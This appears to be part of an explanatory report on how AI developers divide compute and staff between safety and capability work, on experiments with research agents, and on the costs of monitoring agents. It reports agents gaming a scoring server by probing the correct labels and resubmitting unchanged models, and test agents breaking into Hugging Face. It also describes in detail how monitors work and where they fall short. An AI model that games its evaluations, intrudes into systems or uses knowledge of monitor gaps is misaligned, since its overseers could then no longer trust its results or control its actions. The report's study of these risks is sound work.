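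The filing also warns that the pool may be less flexible than this. If Anthropic's needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly, like the training chips in Gan's model that can't serve customers. Anthropic also gets most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well in advance, so a safety team that needs more chips next month will mostly have to get them from other teams.

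Gan also found from these accounts that at least 73 percent of compute spending goes to uses other than paying customers, so he thinks capability research at Anthropic should help pay for safety. But his 64 percent threshold is for capability research alone, while the 73 percent also includes free users, internal use and safety research. If safety gets 6 percent of research compute, capability research exceeds 64 percent of compute spending only if free users and non-research internal use take less than about 5 of the 73 percentage points.

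The 73 percent is also the high end of Gan's range. Elsewhere he says paying customers account for at most 27 to 38 percent of compute spending, which leaves at least 62 to 73 percent for everything else. A 62 percent share would fall short of his threshold even if all of it were capability research. Because these figures are minimums, the true share could be higher and Gan could still be right about Anthropic, but the accounts as he reports them don't establish that he is.

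Critics have objected to how much Anthropic spends on research as well as how it divides that spending. Nathan Calvin publicly listed actions by the company that troubled him, including "massive" internal compute spending to speed up AI research and deals for $500 billion in compute. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that these were ordinary business and came before he called for the industry to slow down. If so, the July figures show how Anthropic divided its compute before that call. The company expects those figures to change if developers coordinate on a slower pace (Anthropic).

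### Counting safety staff from outside

Developers say less about their staff. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist, writing in Mint, asked several of them how many people worked on safety. When they declined to answer, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate the number. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 percent.

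Glass.ai defined safety broadly, including work on security and on protecting users' mental health. It looked for safety workers even under generic titles such as "member of technical staff", and it counted people on temporary safety fellowships and participants in bug bounty programs, who report flaws for a reward. But it would have missed employees who don't describe their work online. People who recently joined a safety team may still have an old job title on LinkedIn, and people working on unreleased models may prefer to say nothing.

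OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low. Anthropic said the count of 119 at the company "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. None of the three gave its own number, and xAI didn't reply.

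The companies are probably right that Glass.ai missed people, because public profiles are a rough source. But each company could have corrected the estimate by publishing its own count, and their objection is hard to accept in full while they keep that number private. Anthropic argues that safety is part of every team, which also makes a count harder to define. An engineer who spends one day a week on safety could count as one person, a fifth of a person or nobody.

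The 3.4 percent and Anthropic's 6 percent aren't directly comparable. The 3.4 percent is a share of all employees at four companies, including people in sales or legal work, while the 6 percent is a share of one company's compute, excluding compute for customers. If a third of the 11,000 employees were researchers and engineers, the 373 would be about 10 percent of them.

Still, the staff count matters for how well people can direct AI labor. If about 3,600 agents were doing safety work at Anthropic, there were around 30 for each of the 119 people Glass.ai found. The real ratio could easily be half or double that. Either way, Anthropic could assign more agents to safety much faster than it could hire people able to judge the quality of the agents' research.

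### Figures for the other developers

Epoch AI estimates how much compute OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) each use for research, training and inference combined. The estimates don't show how much of that compute goes to safety, which is also needed to calculate a safety share. OpenAI has said that it is keeping its 20 percent pledge but hasn't given figures that show this. Glass.ai's estimate of safety staff didn't include Meta.

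OpenAI has been more open about how fast its models improve. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of *pretraining loss* since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic responded with its own the next month. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from large amounts of text. The loss measures how well the model can then compress text, and lower is better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers rarely share such data.

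Loss can't show how a developer divides its compute, and it leaves out the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. It would be more useful if developers also regularly reported how they divide their compute. If a developer moved a tenth of its research compute to safety, outsiders could then check whether its later models improved more slowly. Anthropic similarly hopes its September measurements will help people relate inputs such as compute to outputs such as capabilities (Infobae).

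### What GovAI's metrics would add

The most complete list of metrics that developers could report comes from Chan and colleagues, most of whom worked on it at the research organisation GovAI. Five of the 14 metrics relate most directly to how developers divide compute and labor.

| Metric | What it measures | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Compute distribution | How much compute each research activity uses | Safety shares over time, and any shift towards running agents |
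| Researcher headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Whether enough skilled people remain to direct and check AI labor |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Whether spending is moving from people to chips |
| Researcher time | Hours that people spend on each activity | How much time goes to checking what AI systems produce |
| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI helps them | Whether safety teams gain as much as other teams |

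Anthropic's three September measurements cover AI-led research, compute allocation and the oversight of agents. They overlap with the first row of the table but largely don't cover the other rows. Chan and colleagues consider the first three metrics relatively easy for companies to track. Recording researchers' time would take more work, because it needs special software and raises privacy concerns. They suggest that governments collect data on compute distribution and capital share confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. In the meantime, third parties can estimate headcount and compute from public sources, much as Glass.ai and Epoch AI have done.

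The staff surveys could help show whether safety research is falling behind capability research at a developer whose published safety share is stable. If agents made capability teams three times as productive and safety teams only one and a half times as productive, safety research would fall behind even if the developer kept it at 6 percent of compute. Chan and colleagues think this could happen because safety is harder to measure, whereas Ryan Greenblatt thought alignment research might speed up more. Regular surveys of both kinds of team would give some evidence on who is right, though researchers are often poor judges of their own productivity.

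Headcount matters for a similar reason. Agents that take over routine work could give researchers more time for oversight. But a company could instead employ fewer researchers, and those who remained might lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors (Chan and colleagues). This could happen even while the share of compute the company spends on safety was rising.

### How far outsiders can check

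When METR visited Anthropic as an outside evaluator, the company gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of their progress and interviews with researchers. But Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from METR's report, and it removed most of the key evidence. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could say whether its findings depended on the removed material, but some of that material was hard even to describe without revealing it.

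Sam McCandlish, a cofounder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That is a reasonable argument for hiding techniques that speed up research, but a much weaker one for hiding staff numbers or the share of resources that goes to safety, because learning that a developer has 200 safety researchers wouldn't help a rival build a better model.

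METR was studying the pace of research, so its report doesn't confirm Anthropic's safety shares, which remain the company's own estimates based on its own definitions. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, is among those who want third-party auditors to verify such figures. An auditor would have to check both the chip-hour totals and how the company classified its largest jobs, since misclassifying one large training run could distort the shares more than hundreds of small mistakes.

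### Why a small share can be enough

Some people will find 6 percent alarmingly low. Gan notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic says compute is an imperfect measure of its investment in safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models and some of it relies more on human expertise.

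A developer could plausibly give alignment research a small share of its compute and staff without neglecting it. Researchers can learn a lot about how a model behaves by studying one that already exists, which takes far less compute than training it did. Small teams can also do important work. DeepMind's research on protein folding earned its chief executive a Nobel Prize, and a core team of about a dozen people did most of it, in a company of about 4,000 (Mint).

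A safety share is also an average, so it doesn't measure what safety teams would achieve with the next unit of compute. Teams with 6 percent might have run out of experiments worth doing, or they might have many still waiting for chips. The share can also fall while safety teams gain compute. If research compute grows fourfold in a year and the safety share drops from 6 to 3 percent, safety teams would still have twice as much compute as before.

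But if safety work needs expertise more than chips, as Anthropic says in its defense, a developer that takes it seriously should have a large safety staff. The only available count found few such people. That count is too rough to show that the companies are understaffed, but it makes their refusal to publish staff numbers more important, because those numbers are the natural evidence for the claim that a small compute share is enough.

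Safety teams' requests for compute would be more direct evidence. The refusals OpenAI's team received were more informative than its exact share of compute, because they showed that the team had work it wanted to do and couldn't. A developer could report how much compute its safety teams requested, received and left unused each quarter. Requests can be inflated, so an outside evaluator should examine the refused projects. If the teams received nearly everything they asked for and still had months of results waiting for review, they would need more reviewers rather than more chips.

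## Experiments on what AI labor achieves in alignment research

AI agents could do a lot for safety teams that are short of people to run experiments, and such people are scarce. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that roughly 600 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, still hopes to build an automated researcher as good as the human ones. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gave agents real research problems and measured the results. The agents did very well when they had a score to raise, but badly when they had to work out what would count as an answer.

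### A problem with one clear score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported on nine agents that worked on a problem the Superalignment team had studied in 2023. A weak model, which again stands in for human supervisors, labels training examples, often wrongly, and a strong model has to learn the task from those labels. In the main version of the task, the models judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

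(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scored 60 percent and the ceiling were 80 percent, a student at 70 percent would have recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 97 percent in five days. They chose their own experiments, posted findings to a shared forum, and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking inside the model or reweighting the data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without those hints the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little less than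 three times as much as the humans. A few words of human direction therefore made a large difference, but a fixed workflow made the agents do worse.

The 97 percent figure is probably too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and so practiced on the test itself. Some found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others trained many copies of a model and kept the one that happened to score highest. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified the hacked entries.

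On other datasets, which provide a better test, the agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on math problems and 47 percent on coding, which was still twice the human result. Their second-best method recovered 75 percent on math but made coding worse. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report shows that it was one that had recovered 78 percent. A better method might have worked, and the researchers suspect that their simple way of scoring answers was at fault. Even so, this work had not improved a production model when Anthropic published it.

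### What an agent-hour costs

The agents worked for about 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of model calls and training compute, so each agent-hour cost

$18,000 / 800 = $22.50.

Wen and colleagues don't give a cost for the human researchers' work. If the two researchers worked eight hours on each of the seven days, they worked 112 hours in total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic's researchers paid human experts in a later experiment, their work would have cost $16,800, excluding any chips they used. On these assumptions, the agents got much further than the researchers at a similar cost.

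The $22.50 per agent-hour leaves out most of the human work. People had to choose the problem, build three datasets, remove shortcuts from them, tune the comparison methods, and patch the server when agents found ways around it. They also had to read the winning methods, although Wen and colleagues say this took far less time than inventing them would have. If all this work took 400 hours at $150 an hour, an assumption made only for illustration, the total cost would be $78,000, or $97.50 per agent-hour.

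Much of that human work is a fixed cost, so another hour of running the agents on the same problem would cost a developer close to $22.50. But the agents have already recovered 97 percent of the gap, so they have almost nothing left to gain on that problem. By the marginal rule, the developer should care about what the next hour adds, which would be little until someone set a new problem or got a method working on a production model.

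### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small open model out of the behavior. Each method got about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip.

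The agents tried to improve a model's results on three to five public tests at once. Their score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which falls to zero if any test shows no gain, so they couldn't score well by improving only on an easy test. An AI monitor read each method's code before it ran and rejected any that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

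Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. All ten top methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all of the simulated conversations that the auditing tool Petri used to provoke bad behavior.

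For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model calls, so all five cost at most about $130 over that time, compared with up to $1,200 for a researcher's eight hours. The $4 excludes the cost of the chips that trained the models, so it doesn't show that agents had become five times cheaper since April.

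This result is weaker than it sounds because only the agents could test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would score about 5 points too high by luck. Chen and colleagues read the result as support for a division of labor rather than as a direct comparison. Under that division, people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

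Thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. That seems to contradict the April experiment, where different starting points helped a lot. The newer agents ran on a stronger model and began with a shared survey of the literature, so they may have needed less help. All the runs drew on published human research, so the comparison can't show that human ideas are worthless.

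In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Anthropic describes the winning solution, which used about 2,400 examples, as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That claim should be discounted somewhat, because the early version had already received some alignment training and the agent tuned its data to the same Petri audit used to grade the result, whereas in the main experiment Petri was a separate test. Anthropic's production training also has to address more than ten failures.

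Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, and none of the 39 became a reported method. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitor used here might catch less cheating by agents that were.

### When the original authors grade the work

Agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed at a different kind of task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent, and had the papers' authors grade the results. One paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, covers the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, a topic close to alignment. The other covers detecting when the data in a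 table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional credit for chips.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the researchers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own first thoughts, but dropped them after weak tests on small or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts for many of the reasons the human experts later gave, but the agents added caveats instead of trying something new.

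Both agents also left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, so Kirgis and colleagues had already provided more AI labor than the agents could use well. When the researchers repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. A larger budget would probably not have fixed any of the three papers.

Two questions are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. Later models may do better, since the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model and their early trials with less reasoning produced even worse papers. But the reviewers' complaints were so basic that bias is unlikely to explain both rejections. Chen and colleagues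 used the same model, so the difference in results must come largely from the tasks and how the researchers set them up.

### Why a good score may not carry over to conceptual work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research. In "number-go-up" work, researchers ask whether a metric improved. In "normal science", they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. In conceptual research, they have to think through questions that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle. He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two and worried about the third, because people have a poor record of agreeing on conceptual questions.

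Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, adds that designing tests and metrics is conceptual work, even though researchers usually do it alongside their experiments. In both of Anthropic's experiments, people had done this work before the agents started. They had decided that the performance gap was worth closing and that certain public tests measured deception.

Those decisions are especially difficult in alignment. A capability researcher can test whether a model writes better code by having it write code, but an alignment researcher can't test a possibly dangerous system by giving it the power to do serious harm, so people have to judge how much they can learn from safer tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call such tasks "hard-to-supervise" when human judgment about them is systematically flawed.

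Their main fear is that a safety assessment will be convincing but wrong, even though no agent tried to deceive anyone. Suppose three tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1 percent of the time. But if half of each test's errors come from one shared flaw, all three miss it about 5 percent of the time, or 50 times as often. An assessor who overlooked the shared flaw would be far too confident, even if every individual result were reported correctly.

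Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be worse when agents do the research. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval also removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose a wrong result, but a developer might discover an error in alignment research only after deploying the system.

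Carlsmith answers that automated empirical research could help with the rest. Thousands of agents could test ways of supervising AI systems, study how a model's behavior on easy tasks predicts its behavior on hard ones, and look for signs of *scheming*, in which a system secretly works against its developers. Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem partly because better methods might let people train agents to judge vaguer research questions. For that, the methods must work outside the setting where agents found them, and the one attempt to use them on a production model failed.

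He also lists more mundane ways a developer could fail, such as giving too little compute, staff or time to an AI system that could do excellent alignment research. Experiments on the quality of agents' work can't rule this out.

### Why reviewers can run out before chips do

Chen and colleagues required agents to write a short paper on every method before testing it. At an hour per paper, a person would need 40 working weeks to read all 1,601. One chip running 30-minute tests day and night can test 48 methods a day, enough to keep six such readers busy. The researchers avoided reading every paper by using the scores to choose the few methods worth reading about, which they could do only because they trusted the scores.

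Without such a score, checking results is much slower. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because each review took days of work by experts on the exact question. At that rate, a safety team running a hundred open-ended projects a week would have to ignore most of the results.

Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and running ideas to designing good evaluations, which can take people a lot of work. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reports that standard alignment tests don't measure most of the behaviors involved, and that safety researchers hadn't flagged those behaviors as especially worrying. The researchers could reproduce the behaviors only because they knew what to look for, and even then it took a great deal of labor. They are now developing agents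 to build tests for such behaviors, but those agents start from a person's description of the behavior.

Agents could take over some of the checking, as the code monitor did for Chen and colleagues, but they aren't yet reliable enough to do it alone. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that current research agents can't adequately locate score gaming in other work, and that people are still pivotal in coming up with ideas for new benchmarks. Carlsmith points out that people could review results while the agents carry on, and step in only when they see a problem. The agents would then not have to wait for reviewers, though the reviewers would still have just as much to read.

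### Which research speeds up first

Chan and colleagues think agents could help capability teams more than safety teams. Similarly, one forecaster predicts that AI will make most capability research ten times faster before it does the same for safety research. The forecaster rated five areas of each on seven factors, from 1 to 10, where a higher number means that AI can speed up the work more easily. This table shows the average of the five ratings in each group for each factor.

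| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Short of labor more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
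| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.5 |

The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out. Capability research has much clearer feedback, but safety research is limited more by labor, which agents supply. Insight, incentives and the risk of sabotage make the overall comparison favor capability research. The weight on the labor shortage would have to more than double for the comparison to favor safety research. Pretraining research is an exception, because it needs so much compute that extra labor helps it less than it helps some safety work, such as testing for dangerous capabilities.

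The forecaster averaged their own judgments with those of several chatbots after about a week's work, and calls the resulting ratings highly uncertain. One reader objected that AI systems may not scheme at all, in which case the sabotage factor would be irrelevant, but the ranking stays the same without it. Another noted that some safety work needs quantity more than quality. For example, researchers who test monitors can use thousands of mediocre simulated attacks.

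A more serious objection is about how long it takes to measure progress. Once AI systems can do tasks that last weeks, capability researchers will have to wait weeks to learn whether a new system is better, or find a quicker substitute. The reader who raised this objection thought alignment researchers could still learn a lot from short tests, since they were never able to run the most natural long test, which is to give a system power and see what it does. Chen and colleagues expect nearly the opposite. They think harder alignment failures may appear only during days of agentic work, and that capability researchers will keep getting feedback more easily. Nobody has measured which group will have to wait longer.

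A developer could change the predicted order. The forecaster suggests giving safety teams a new model a month before capability teams get it. During that month, the safety teams would have better AI labor than the capability teams, whatever their share of the chips.

### Speeding up the skills that alignment needs

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny have proposed changing the order in which AI systems gain abilities. They would first improve the skills that alignment research lacks most, such as careful reasoning about questions with no answer key, so that AI systems can take over safety work before they gain even more dangerous abilities. They also think handing over this work is safer when the systems are less capable overall.

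Critics worry that the same skills would also help capability research. Agents that fail to notice a dead end, as in the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, fail at both alignment and capability research. Narrow techniques have also spread before, as when asking models to think step by step began as a simple prompt and led to models trained to reason at length about everything. Critics add that a safety team can't safely hand work to a system it doesn't trust, however good the system is at philosophy, and that research on trustworthiness is less likely to help capability research.

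Suppose that better reasoning makes alignment research 30 percent faster and capability research 20 percent faster. A dangerous system that was 12 months away would then be 10 months away. Alignment researchers would get 1.3 times as much done per month for 10 months instead of 12, which is about 8 percent more in total. But anyone whose work doesn't get faster, such as a government negotiating limits on AI, would lose two months. Greenblatt and Stastny acknowledge that their proposal might speed up AI in general. The proposal is hard to judge because nobody has shown that developers can improve these skills for alignment without improving them for everything else.

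### Whether alignment research needs less compute

The experiments so far have used very little compute. Chen and colleagues tested 1,601 methods, each with up to 30 minutes of training on a single chip, for a total of at most about 800 chip-hours. The fleet that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025 could supply that in about two seconds. Evaluating the methods and running the agents took more compute, but still a trivial amount for a large developer. Half-hour jobs on a single chip could also run on machines that would otherwise be idle.

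These experiments needed little compute because they used small models. Wen and colleagues warn that ideas found on small models may fail on large ones, and that some ideas work only on large ones. To test ideas at that scale, safety teams need access to the developer's biggest models and enough linked chips to train them. Testing an alignment method that changes how a model learns from the start could require an experiment as large as a training run. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly lacked the compute to pursue ambitious ideas, so these experiments' small compute needs don't by themselves justify giving safety a small share.

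If failures take days to appear, research will need more time and much more compute. For example, if testing one method took 20 three-day runs on eight chips each, it would use 11,520 chip-hours. Testing 150 methods would use about 1.7 million, or roughly an hour of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. A large developer would have enough compute for this. But if agents have to learn from one round of tests before designing the next, they can complete only ten rounds in a month, compared with 48 a day in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. More time would then help the developer more than additional chips would.

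A developer therefore can't determine how much AI labor alignment research gets just by setting its share of compute. A team running short tests on small models can use many agents and few chips, while a team checking one promising method on a production model may need a large cluster for a week and hardly any agents. If both teams get the same percentage of the fleet, the first will have chips it can't use while the second waits for more.

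## What monitoring and evaluation cost

Each agent a developer adds, whether it works on alignment or capability, creates more activity to monitor. Monitoring uses compute each time an agent acts, and sometimes a person has to decide whether the agent did something wrong. The resources needed for evaluation depend mostly on how many models a developer builds and how many tests it runs on each. If the number of agents quadruples and nothing else changes, monitoring needs four times as much compute and evaluation needs no more than before. If one fixed budget covered both, adding agents would gradually leave less for evaluation.

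Compute is only part of the cost, and the other parts grow for different reasons.

| Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Compute for monitoring | More agent activity, more thorough checks |
| Compute for evaluation | More models, more tests, longer tests |
| Human and AI labor to build and run both | New kinds of agents, test environments and misbehavior |
| Human review | More alerts, alerts that take longer to judge |
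| Delay to the work | Checks that agents have to wait for, false alarms that stop work |

### How much activity Anthropic checks

Anthropic uses two kinds of monitor on its agents. An *online* monitor checks every action on the company's main internal platform before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this monitor checked more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. That comes to about 21,000 blocked actions, or nearly 700 a day. An *offline* monitor reads transcripts of what agents have already done. It flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases went to people.

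The offline monitor flagged one or two transcripts per thousand, according to Business Today, so it must have processed 50 to 100 million a week. If a person needs an hour to judge a transcript, the 50 cases are a little more than one full-time job. Judging all 100,000 flagged transcripts would take 2,500 people.

These figures describe coverage and workload, but they can't show how much misconduct the monitors missed. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal for testing developers' monitors, separates the claim that monitors cover every internal use of AI from the claim that they would detect a rogue agent. Anthropic would have published the same figures whether its monitor caught 90 percent of harmful actions or half of them. If every blocked action was harmful, about 2,400 harmful actions went ahead in August in the first case and about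 21,000 in the second.

The 50 weekly cases may be all that look serious, or only as many as the reviewers can handle. A developer could estimate what its monitors miss by planting examples of misconduct among ordinary transcripts and counting how many the monitors find, but that takes more staff and compute.

### What each check costs

Some of the best measurements of how much compute monitoring uses come from filters on customers' conversations. Anthropic trains separate models, called Constitutional Classifiers, to recognize attempts to get dangerous information out of Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7 percent to the compute needed for inference. That figure assumes efficient engineering, and Anthropic had already switched to a smaller model for the classifiers. A company that used half its compute to serve customers would need almost 12 percent more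 compute in total to run such classifiers on all of their conversations. The classifiers also raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

A developer can reduce the average compute used for monitoring by running a check that needs little compute on every exchange and a more demanding one only on exchanges that look suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests this design. The first check is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the internal activity of the model it protects. The model already produces that activity while writing its answer, so the probe needs very little extra compute. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier examines it, and the system averages the two scores.

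The best probe resisted attacks almost as well as the separate classifiers, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. That matters less in a first check, where a false alarm only leads to a second check. The probe and the classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

The average cost of a two-stage check is

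cost of the cheap check + (share of actions sent on × cost of the full check).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer's agents take a billion actions a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. The full check adds 24 percent to the compute an action uses, and the light check adds 1 percent. The light check can be set to send the full check either 5 percent of actions, including 950 of the harmful ones, or 20 percent, including 990. The full check flags 90 percent of the harmful actions it receives and one in 10,000 of the harmless ones. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each alert, and each works 160 hours a month.

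| Actions that get the full check | Extra compute | Harmful actions caught | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.2 percent | 855 | 6 |
| 20 percent | 5.8 percent | 891 | 22 |
| All, with no cheap check | 24 percent | 900 | 105 |

Raising the share of actions that get the full check from 5 to 20 percent catches 36 more harmful actions, about ten for each added percentage point of compute. Raising it from 20 to 100 percent catches only 9 more and adds another 18 points. A developer would therefore need a very good reason to give every action the full check.

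Reviewers are a bigger constraint than chips. Most of the alerts they review are false alarms, because harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones. If the full check wrongly flagged one harmless action in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the developer could check 20 percent of actions with about 3 reviewers instead of 22. Making the full check more accurate could therefore be worth more than the compute to run it more often. The example is somewhat optimistic. Actions that already look suspicious are probably harder to judge, so the full check would make more mistakes on them.

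### Having the model check its own conversations

Anthropic has since found a check for customer misuse that uses even less compute. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it replies. A separate classifier has to process the conversation from the beginning, but Claude still has the results of doing so in memory, so it only has to process a short instruction and write a very brief assessment. This includes the kind of harm involved and a priority score for human review.

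The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports in *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* that this takes about ten extra tokens (short pieces of text) per check and adds less than 2 percent to the compute, compared with about 24 percent for Anthropic's earlier system and up to 16 percent for OpenAI's. The gap between the last two may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's figure may be a share of the total compute, including the monitoring. Measured that way, the figure for Anthropic's earlier system would be about 19 percent.

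On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1 percent (Zhang and colleagues). In a million harmless conversations, that would be 10,000 false alarms, far too many to send directly to human reviewers. The 78 percent is measured against another AI classifier, so it doesn't account for any harm that both missed.

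Even so, since June 2026 self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified. But a developer shouldn't expect the same savings when it monitors its own agents. In customer misuse, the suspect is usually the customer. When the developer is worried that the model itself is misaligned, the model's assessment of its own conduct is much weaker evidence.

### OpenAI's 20 percent overhead

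OpenAI widened its internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Until then, it had focused on internal agents and its largest runs of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error, and not all other training runs or inference with tools were monitored. Under the new requirement, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitors must cover all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. For Astra, a stronger model, they must cover all inference with tools.

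The system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads.

That is at least ten times the overhead Prothom Alo gives for self-assessment, even though OpenAI also starts with a check that uses little compute. Agents may take more compute to investigate than conversations, because a harmless-looking action can be part of a harmful plan. OpenAI may also have chosen to investigate more cases, since a rogue agent can do a lot of damage.

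The 20 percent is a share of monitored inference, which is only part of a developer's compute. If agents and other monitored work use 30 of a developer's 100 research chips, monitoring takes another 6, which must come from the other 70. That would equal the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic reported for all its safety work in one week of July. A developer with that share could double it by counting monitoring as safety work, without running any more alignment experiments. If the monitored work grew to 60 chips, monitoring would take 12.

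Developers can run offline monitors more cheaply than online ones by waiting for idle machines, whereas an online monitor has to run when the agent acts and so needs chips that are always available. But each hour of waiting gives a misbehaving agent another hour to act.

### What evaluations cost

Evaluation costs are harder to compare, because an evaluation can be anything from an automated quiz to months of work by outside experts. Kirgis and colleagues budgeted $3,000 per agent for model calls, plus days of expert grading. Apollo Research's four-month assignment at OpenAI takes six people. At an assumed $150 an hour and 160 hours a month each, their labor would cost $576,000, not counting compute.

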